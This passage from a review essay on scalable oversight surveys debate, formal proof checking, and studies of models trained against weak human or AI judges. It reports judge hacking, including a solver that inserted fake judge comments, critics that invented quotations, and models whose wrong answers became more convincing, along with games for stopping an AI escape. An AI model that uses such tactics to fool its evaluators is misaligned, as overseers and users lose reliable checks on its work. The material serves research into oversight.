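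Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that stable arguments exist wherever there is enough independent evidence, but a judge may not be able to tell whether evidence is independent. The protocol's designers had listed this difficulty as unsolved, and *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by someone outside the field, takes it up. The problem is the same as that of Goldman's blind followers, with pieces of evidence in place of experts. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-authored the 2026 revision of the Brown-Cohen paper, found and fixed an error in the original main theorem, which relied on a faulty definition of stability.

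Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that the protocol did not solve her original examples. She had always accepted that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring suspicious arguments, but the difficulty was to do this without also rejecting honest ones. The stability condition leaves that problem unsolved for any honest argument that is long and fragile. Irving agreed that experiments would have to show how often this matters. He added that Bob must have access to whatever Alice knows, so the guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger model. Barnes also wanted experiments to test whether a method gets the right answer with very high reliability, instead of whether it beats a comparison method by a statistically significant margin. None of the debate experiments with human judges described so far would come close to that standard.

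*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how a developer might argue that a model trained through debate is safe. That argument relies on good human input and a protocol free of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving described designing a working training method as the biggest open empirical question.

### A proof that a program checked in full

These methods handle mathematical proofs badly, because a proof can run to millions of steps and a single wrong one can ruin it. But checking by steps has succeeded most completely in mathematics, because a computer can check every step. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every inference in a formal proof goes back to the basic rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its kernel, a small program,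 accepts or rejects each one.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, was about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein describes his own check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel also found no errors.

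An obfuscated argument misleads people because they can examine only a few of its steps. Here the computers examined every step, so nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude, or guess where a mistake might be.

People still have to judge whether the theorem in the computer is the one they care about. A post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The code is wrong because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would not accept a proof of this false statement. But an AI system could prove a true statement that only resembles the intended one, and the kernel would accept the proof.

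Such mismatches occur in practice. OpenAI released 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so. Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

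The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of it more than a year before the proof, as part of Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Experts had vetted that statement, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that. People who had no part in finding the proof had therefore settled what would count as success, which is much safer than letting the system being tested decide.

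The checking program may also have faults. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models found a burst of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers during 2026, raising the worry that a model might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. He supervised Claude in writing a new checker and proving that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that the set theory used in the argument is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that the software that translates the checker into machine code could still introduce errors. Breitner therefore produced a second version in a different programming language, which is unlikely to have the same fault. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran both versions and several other checkers on the proof. Goldman's rule about agreement applies to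 programs as well as people, and these checkers add evidence because they would probably fail in different ways.

Mathematicians could be sure of the result before anyone had written out a complete explanation that a person could follow. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses in places where the formal argument had not yet been translated into ordinary mathematics. A much shorter formal proof, of about 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November and passed its checks the next day.

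### Advice that no program can check

A patient who asks about laser eye surgery cannot get an answer of this kind. Someone could write a formal model of the operation's risks, costs and benefits, and Lean could confirm that the benefits outweigh the risks and costs in that model. The result would depend on the estimated complication rate, which is only as reliable as the trials behind it, and on how much this patient minds wearing glasses. Neither follows from the axioms of mathematics, and Lean's kernel would not detect a false figure for either.

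The method of random checks has a similar problem. The conference organiser could list every requirement for a conflict-free schedule, but nobody can do the same for good medical advice. The list might omit a medical condition that the patient never thought to mention. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit their guarantees to claims that are definitely true or false and have usable checks, and they exclude contested judgements. Much advice on public policy falls outside those limits. For example, whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre depends on how people will respond and on how residents weigh cleaner air against the cost to commuters.

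A program can still check parts of such advice, for example by recomputing a sum or confirming that a quotation appears in a trial report. This leaves the overseer with fewer things to judge, but someone must still decide whether the verified parts support the recommendation. Ought's judges faced that kind of decision in the case of the film banned in China, where the argument looked complete but lacked evidence for its main point.

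## Training a model to satisfy a judge weaker than itself

Where no program can check an answer, developers have to train models on the verdicts of judges who make mistakes. In most of the experiments with human judges, the adviser was a fixed model, so the verdicts didn't change how it answered. But in training, every verdict changes the model, making it more likely to produce whatever the judge accepted, whether or not the judge was right.

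Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and a judge accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 65% of all answers, and 23% of the accepted answers are wrong. Training can raise the acceptance rate by making more answers right, or by replacing wrong answers the judge would reject with wrong answers it would accept. If the remaining questions are too hard for the model, only the second is possible. Acceptance could then reach 100% while accuracy stays at 50%, and half of the accepted answers would be wrong.

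The judge in this example is no worse than before, but the 30% figure described the untrained model's mistakes, and the trained model makes different ones. This is judge hacking, which can arise without any intention to deceive when a model is rewarded for answers the judge accepts.

### People judging a model before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in human evaluators. They trained two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to a question about a text from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve competition problems.

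Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument, with the text in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

Collecting human verdicts during training would have been too expensive, so Wen and colleagues used automatic rewards instead. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of arguments about the same kind of text and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. For the programming problems, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

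| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The figures for wrong answers accepted cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its answers to those questions became more convincing while remaining wrong. In the first case, after training, the readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so neither group was making less effort.

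Before training, the reading model sometimes drifted from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently, and its invented quotations and statistics were more plausible. The programming model's code became harder to read and contained fewer of the slips that students looked for first. One wrong program passed all four tests that a student wrote, but only 27% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose and people accepted far fewer additional wrong answers.

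### What was wrong with the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in an ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the texts so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the text at all. When a model cannot find the answer and its judge cannot check it, training can improve little except the model's argument.

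Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave the whole text to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original setup, did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the original failure, but the older model or the lack of reasoning probably contributed.

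Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment. In the programming experiment, the software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the result.

Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They pointed out that cutting texts is common in training software, and said they had withheld the text from the reward model to imitate hurried raters who cannot check a long document. They compared this with debate experiments that hide the text from the judge. But judges in those experiments had verified quotations and, in debates, an opponent to point out mistakes, while the reward model had neither.

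The original study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. Its measurements of people are still informative, because they accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained this way. The corrected version is only partly reassuring, because giving the reward model the text removes the difficulty that an overseer faces. On the reading questions, neither version paired a model that could find the right answer with a judge that could not check it.

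### Why users inherit the raters' mistakes

A lay user looks for many of the same signs as a rater, such as a consistent argument, a relevant quotation, or a program that runs when they try it. If raters reliably reject answers that contradict themselves, training will remove contradictions from right and wrong answers alike, and consistency will no longer help the user tell them apart. Many of Recchia's successful participants relied on catching the assistant in a contradiction, a method that would then work less well.

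The errors left after training are disproportionately ones that raters missed, and a user who checks answers the way raters did will probably miss them too. The user would do better to try checks that raters probably had no time for, such as opening the medical trial an answer cites or running a program on an unusual input.

Users can also cause the problem, because some developers train models on their feedback. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems through feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

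### Weaker models as judges

Training can require more human verdicts than researchers can afford, so many studies use a weaker AI model as the judge. Some of these studies do no training and only measure how accurate the judge's verdicts would be as a reward.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy in 2024 on nine sets of questions, including sets on mathematics, logic, science and images. The debaters and consultants were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every set, but outperforming a judge who answers alone is a harder test.

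When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, debate usually passed this test, although judges did even better when they could read the text themselves. On text questions where nobody had extra information, the results were mixed. GPT-3.5 judged more accurately with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, both did better alone.

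Some judges failed to use good arguments. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case.

When the consultant chose its own answer, it was about as likely to convince judges of a wrong answer as of a correct one. Training on such verdicts would reward a model's mistakes almost as readily as its correct answers.

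*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a clearer benefit and investigates when it occurs. One copy of a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. Neither had to defend an answer it thought wrong. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct.

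They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Hearing from the critic as well as the solver raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers, the error that matters most in training, fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points.

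The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, a small OpenAI model judged a larger one. When the small model's verdict was right, it had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the disagreement instead of investigating it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any pair.

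This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. It also poses a problem for overseers, who need a critic that knows more than they do but must still be able to check its objections. A critic of code can supply an input that makes the program fail, but a critic of medical advice may be unable to offer anything so easy to check.

### What happens during training

A judge that starts out accurate may not stay accurate once a model trains against it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. In the main experiment, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

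To find out whether the answers or the judge had changed, the study gave the original judge wrong answers from before and after training. The share it accepted rose from 65% to 89% for a four-billion-parameter model, and from 44% to 93% for an eight-billion-parameter model. When the same training procedure rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's verdicts did not become inflated.

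In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers tested whether an opponent could prevent this. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge replaces the human raters of RLHF. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-level mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which argued against the solution and received the remaining share as its reward.

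Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept most of its gains. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it was trained on the AI judge's verdicts without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic thus closed about 45% of that gap. The gain of two points is small, but the stability is useful because an overseer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and would not know when to stop training.

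This success depended on restricting the critic. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge mistook length for quality. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. The paper also cites a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

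Telling the critic to be honest made little difference. Some versions of its instructions asked it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode them, and late in training it rarely did so. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. It learned slowly, even though the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately. Irving's original case for debate depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell, but a refutation helps little if the judge doesn't recognise it.

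When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Software could have caught these quotations, as it did in the debates about stories, but a false claim that a step does not follow is much harder for software to catch.

### Whether the gap in ability decides the outcome

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to put numbers on the gap in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent trying to get past it, and had many pairs of models play. Each model received a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the guard's chance of winning is

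1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G is the guard's rating and H is the opponent's. Engels and colleagues then estimated how skill in each role rises with a model's general ability.

They used these estimates to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose overseers have a 600-point advantage in some game, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. An overseer then wins 76% of the time against an opponent whose general ability is 400 points higher. With one intermediate model, each step succeeds 91% of the time and the whole chain 83%. Intermediate models help only when the game already favours the overseer. If neither role has an advantage, the single step succeeds 9% of the time and the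 two-step chain only 6%.

For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the secret opponent in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for larger gaps. Debate appears to work much better than the rest, but Engels and colleagues followed a design by Kenton in which the judge chooses between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The other figures come from simplified games. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and describing an escape in a role-play differs from carrying one out. The models also weren't trained to beat a particular guard.

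In October 2026, Wang (2026) examined what happens with such training in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* Two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, learned school mathematics from the verdicts of several fixed judges, in 12 combinations. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points in any combination, but the judges accepted more answers in all 11 combinations for which Wang had recorded this. These are some of the results for the smaller model after 150 training steps:

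| Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model improved by 5.4 points. The smaller one showed no clear improvement but still finished at 32%, so the judges' mistakes probably caused the steep falls in the table.

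A comparison by Wang suggests that the gap in ability does not determine how soon a judge is fooled. A judge about six times the size of the 0.5-billion model was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a judge about five times the size of the 1.5-billion model. How deeply a judge was eventually fooled depended more on how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones before training (a correlation of −0.69). Size alone predicted this poorly, as the three largest judges in the table show.

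Twelve combinations are too few to rule out the gap as an explanation, and nearly all of these judges were larger than the models they judged. The one smaller judge solved the problems about as well as its model did. The results therefore provide little evidence about the much weaker overseers that Engels and colleagues had in mind, but they do show that a model can defeat a larger judge. Before relying on a judge, a developer should measure how well it recognises wrong answers on the task, and keep measuring during training.

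### What an AI judge can stand in for

Some of the errors that fooled these judges would not fool many people. One accepted answer in Wang's study added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31. A human rater with a minute to check would probably catch that, and would probably notice if a solution contained comments written as if by the judge. Raters could also warn each other about a trick once they had seen it, whereas the same trick works on a fixed judge every time. But people get tired and can lose track of long technical arguments. Carro also found that the same debates helped people more than AI judges, so the size of an effect on one should not be assumed to hold for the other.

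The judge and the trained model also usually have similar designs and training data. The DeepMind researchers warn that the gap between people and a superhuman system may cause different kinds of failure. They add that if developers use each generation of models to judge the next, experiments with AI judges will resemble the real situation quite closely. The AI judge would then be the actual overseer rather than a stand-in for a person, though people would still have to decide whether to trust it.

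AI judges are most useful for finding out how a training method can fail. Researchers can examine thousands of an AI judge's verdicts, and if a method fails with that judge, they need a good explanation before anyone tries it with people. Success with an AI judge is less likely to carry over to human raters, because they may have weaknesses that the AI judge lacks.

Researchers can partly test this by comparing the substitute's verdicts with people's. Wen and colleagues did so for their programming reward and found that passing the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, almost as high as the correlation between different people's ratings (0.63). Developers would have to repeat the comparison throughout training, since a substitute that agrees with people about a model's early answers may disagree with them about the answers it learns to give later.

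## Raters checking AI answers with the help of another AI

Developers can combine human raters with AI by letting people decide while an AI makes up for some of the time and knowledge they lack. In the main recent studies of this arrangement, the raters are members of the public hired online. Like overseers, they decide whether an AI's output is acceptable, but they have roughly a lay user's knowledge of the subject.

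### Critiques written by an AI

In early work at OpenAI, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to point out flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Paid labellers then listed every flaw they could find, either alone or with up to eight suggestions from the model. Those with suggestions found about 50% more flaws. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide, and labellers caught it 45% of the time with suggestions and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra criticisms were not mostly false alarms. But the model was better at recognising that a summary was flawed than at naming the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

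False alarms were a bigger problem with code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written. A critic based on GPT-4 caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though those contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems, especially in its longer reviews.

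When contractors started from the critic's draft, they often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The contractors and the critic together caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms, which they could do because they understood the code and could run it. A lay user often could not tell a real bug from an imaginary one.

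### Routing doubtful sentences to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues), a Google DeepMind study first posted in October 2025, asked people without special training to judge whether single sentences were accurate, for example that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. These raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and could search the web. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the right answer. In an earlier talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers described the design as a kind of sandwich, because the AI fact-checker was better than the raters but worse than experts.

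The AI fact-checker, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims and searched the web for evidence. It then selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence score was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

The AI was more accurate than the raters overall. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote in the same round). But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence score was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%.

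Jain and colleagues therefore used the people's verdict on those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest. The gain over the AI alone is the share of sentences sent to people, multiplied by their advantage on those sentences:

(280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points.

That raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The formula has the same form as the one for Recchia's deference rule, but here the AI's confidence score determines who answers, so people do not have to know when they are better than the AI.

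The method cannot correct mistakes the AI is confident about. The same figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes. About 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences, and nobody would have checked the other 125.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI's research could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though its verdicts there were worse than theirs. They gave nine groups of about 70 people different parts of the AI's output, while a tenth group worked without it. These are three of the results for individual raters:

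| What people saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Jain and colleagues report that the fall from the unaided level was highly significant.

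Only the display with search results and quotations clearly improved overall accuracy (p = .023). It helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong. The fuller display helped more when the AI was right, but it also led people to accept the AI's mistakes. Jain and colleagues measured this over-reliance by checking whether raters with help were less accurate than unaided raters on sentences the AI had judged wrongly.

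Showing a verdict with the confidence score also caused over-reliance (p = .042). A verdict alone lowered accuracy on the AI's mistakes too, but the drop was not statistically significant. Reasons and scores may make a verdict more persuasive without making it easier to check. A rater can read a quotation and open its source page, but the AI's interpretation may rest on a misunderstanding that the rater cannot detect. The quotations could also help when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

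Raters relied too much on the AI even when the display warned them that the material could be misleading. Some raters could also double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but when the AI was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than people who worked for the same bonus without help.

Another group saw two full reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This amounts to a single-round debate. It caused no over-reliance but did not help either, and raters were right 64.9% of the time. The two reports together had twice as much text as any other display, so many raters may have ignored them. The AI also had not been trained to argue both sides.

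Hiding the verdict is not always the best choice. Compared with quotations alone, the fuller display gained about 7 points where the AI was right and lost about 19 where it was wrong. If those differences stayed the same on other sentences, people would do better with the verdict whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time:

19 ÷ (7 + 19) = 0.73, or 0.74 before rounding.

A lay user who asks a reliable assistant ordinary questions will often be above that level, where simply accepting the verdict would usually work even better. Raters who receive only the doubtful cases are below it, and an overseer relies on these raters to correct the AI.

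### How practice changed the result

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the quotations-only test and let everyone from the earlier rounds take part. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%.

That is two points better than the 89.3% from people without AI help, but the unaided ratings came from the first round, when people had less experience with the task. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. On the doubtful sentences they scored 74.1%, close to the 75.1% that individuals had scored in the repeated test with quotations.

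In that later round, sending the doubtful sentences to unaided people gave 90.3% accuracy, and giving those people quotations made it 90.5%, a negligible difference. The full display with confidence scores lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% was therefore probably due to practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The earlier comparison is better evidence that quotations help, because its separate groups worked during the same period. Its raters were fairly inexperienced, so it is more relevant to lay users than to a professional oversight team.

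The gain from routing is better supported, because it appeared again with the practised raters. But the researchers chose the 62% cut-off by looking at results for the same sentences, and later reused those sentences and the AI's verdicts, so accuracy on new sentences might be slightly lower.

### Explanations that persuade when they are wrong

An earlier experiment found a similar difference between evidence and explanations. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, hired 80 people online to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify from Wikipedia. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. Each person judged 20 claims, either unaided or with one of four kinds of help. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations using ten Wikipedia passages about each claim, and its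 verdicts were right 78% of the time.

| What people saw | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all the claims, people were 74% accurate with the explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% unaided. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. Someone looking only at speed and overall accuracy would have chosen the explanation, although it made people considerably worse at noticing when GPT-3.5 was wrong.

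People who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 labeled a claim about a man's death and burial false, then listed facts that supported the claim. Many of Recchia's successful participants had relied on the same cue.

Adding the passages to the explanation did not clearly reduce over-reliance. With only 16 people in each group, the difference between the 43% in the last row and the 35% for the explanation alone might be due to chance. But the result suggests that supplying evidence is not enough if people also see the conclusion. Recchia's freelancers similarly became surer of GPT-4's mistakes when they searched the web after reading its answer.

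Explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance, but they made people less accurate when GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation was right. Jain's two-sided reports neither helped nor harmed people. Two-sided arguments were not clearly better than showing people the source material in either study.

### What people and an AI could achieve together

Shi and colleagues looked for the same kind of gain in a wider range of oversight tasks. Their 3,957 questions came from eight datasets and included factual questions, judgements about whether a chatbot is being deceptive, and decisions about whether a household robot should refuse a task. Without help, panels of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Their answers overlapped as follows:

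| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew which answer to take would be right whenever either source was, so their accuracy would be

65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%.

This is the best result that choosing between the two answers could achieve, almost 13 points above Sonnet alone. A second AI would have been less useful than people. On the questions set aside for testing, a perfect choice between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have given 74.9%, compared with 78–79% for either model paired with people, because the two models shared more mistakes with each other than either did with people.

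The 78.0% probably overstates the room for improvement on the AI, because it includes lucky guesses. If an AI with 65.3% accuracy and a coin toss both answered two-option questions, at least one of them would be right 82.7% of the time, but nobody could use the coin to improve on the AI. About half of Shi's questions have only two possible answers, and people no doubt guessed on some of them.

Raters who did not see Sonnet's candidate answers were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, or 12.7% of all questions. Raters who saw the candidate answers were right on only 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. At that lower rate, people would correct Sonnet on about 7% of all questions, and the best possible combined accuracy would fall from 78.0% to about 72%. Shi and colleagues call the comparison observational because they cannot confirm that they assigned people at random,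 so the difference could partly reflect who took part.

Choosing between the two sources' answers after the fact added little. The researchers tried several confidence measures and routing rules in 260 combinations of dataset, method and raters. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points worse than using the better source throughout. For Sonnet and unaided people, the best single rule raised accuracy over all the test questions from about 67% to 68%. Choosing perfectly between their answers would have given 79%.

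### Why Jain's team gained more

Jain's successful display showed people sources without an answer. Shi's raters saw either candidate answers with reasons or a series of smaller questions that Gemini had mostly answered already (96% of them for questions about different cultures). So Shi's experiment mostly tested the kind of help that Jain had found harmful, and it provides no evidence against showing quotations alone.

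One of Shi's examples shows how AI help could mislead raters. A chatbot had given a user information that assumed the user was male, and then said it had no information about the user's gender. The answer key counts this as deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's suggestions included both possible answers: that the chatbot was being truthful, and that its earlier reply had implied the user was male. Two of the three raters who saw these suggestions chose "truthful".

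Hiding which candidate Sonnet preferred did not protect the raters. In the deception tasks, when Sonnet's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive.

Routing added little even when people had no help, which different displays cannot explain. The confidence score matters more here. Jain's AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences below the cut-off and, by the same arithmetic as before, on about 92% of those above it. In Shi's study, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, and Gemini's was higher 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A weak confidence score had also limited the routing that Xu and colleagues tried.

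On one group of household robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But consistency was a poor signal of who was right, because Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. A rule that compared the agreement among Sonnet's five answers with the agreement among the three people lost 39 correct refusals by people on unsafe tasks, because all five of Sonnet's answers were the same.

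The type of question probably mattered too. Shi's largest significant gain from routing between Sonnet and unaided people was on factual questions that require a web search, the closest match to Jain's task. The best rule raised accuracy on these questions from 81.2% to 86.2%. Routing added almost nothing to the accuracy of Gemini, which was already right on 89.2% of them. In Xu's study, splitting questions into parts improved people's accuracy on such factual questions by 10 points but made no difference in any of the three deception datasets. The parts in those datasets covered what a conversation was about, not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

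A fact-checker can often find a web page that settles whether a sentence is true, but no outside source can settle whether a chatbot is deceiving someone if that depends on how two of its statements fit together. An assistant could still show raters the relevant passages without giving a verdict. In the gender example, it could have put the two replies side by side. Shi and colleagues did not test this, but they consider it a promising place to start. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. They want researchers to try both methods on answers that an AI gets wrong with high confidence, since routing by confidence may never send those answers to a person.

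## Members of the public asking a chatbot for medical advice

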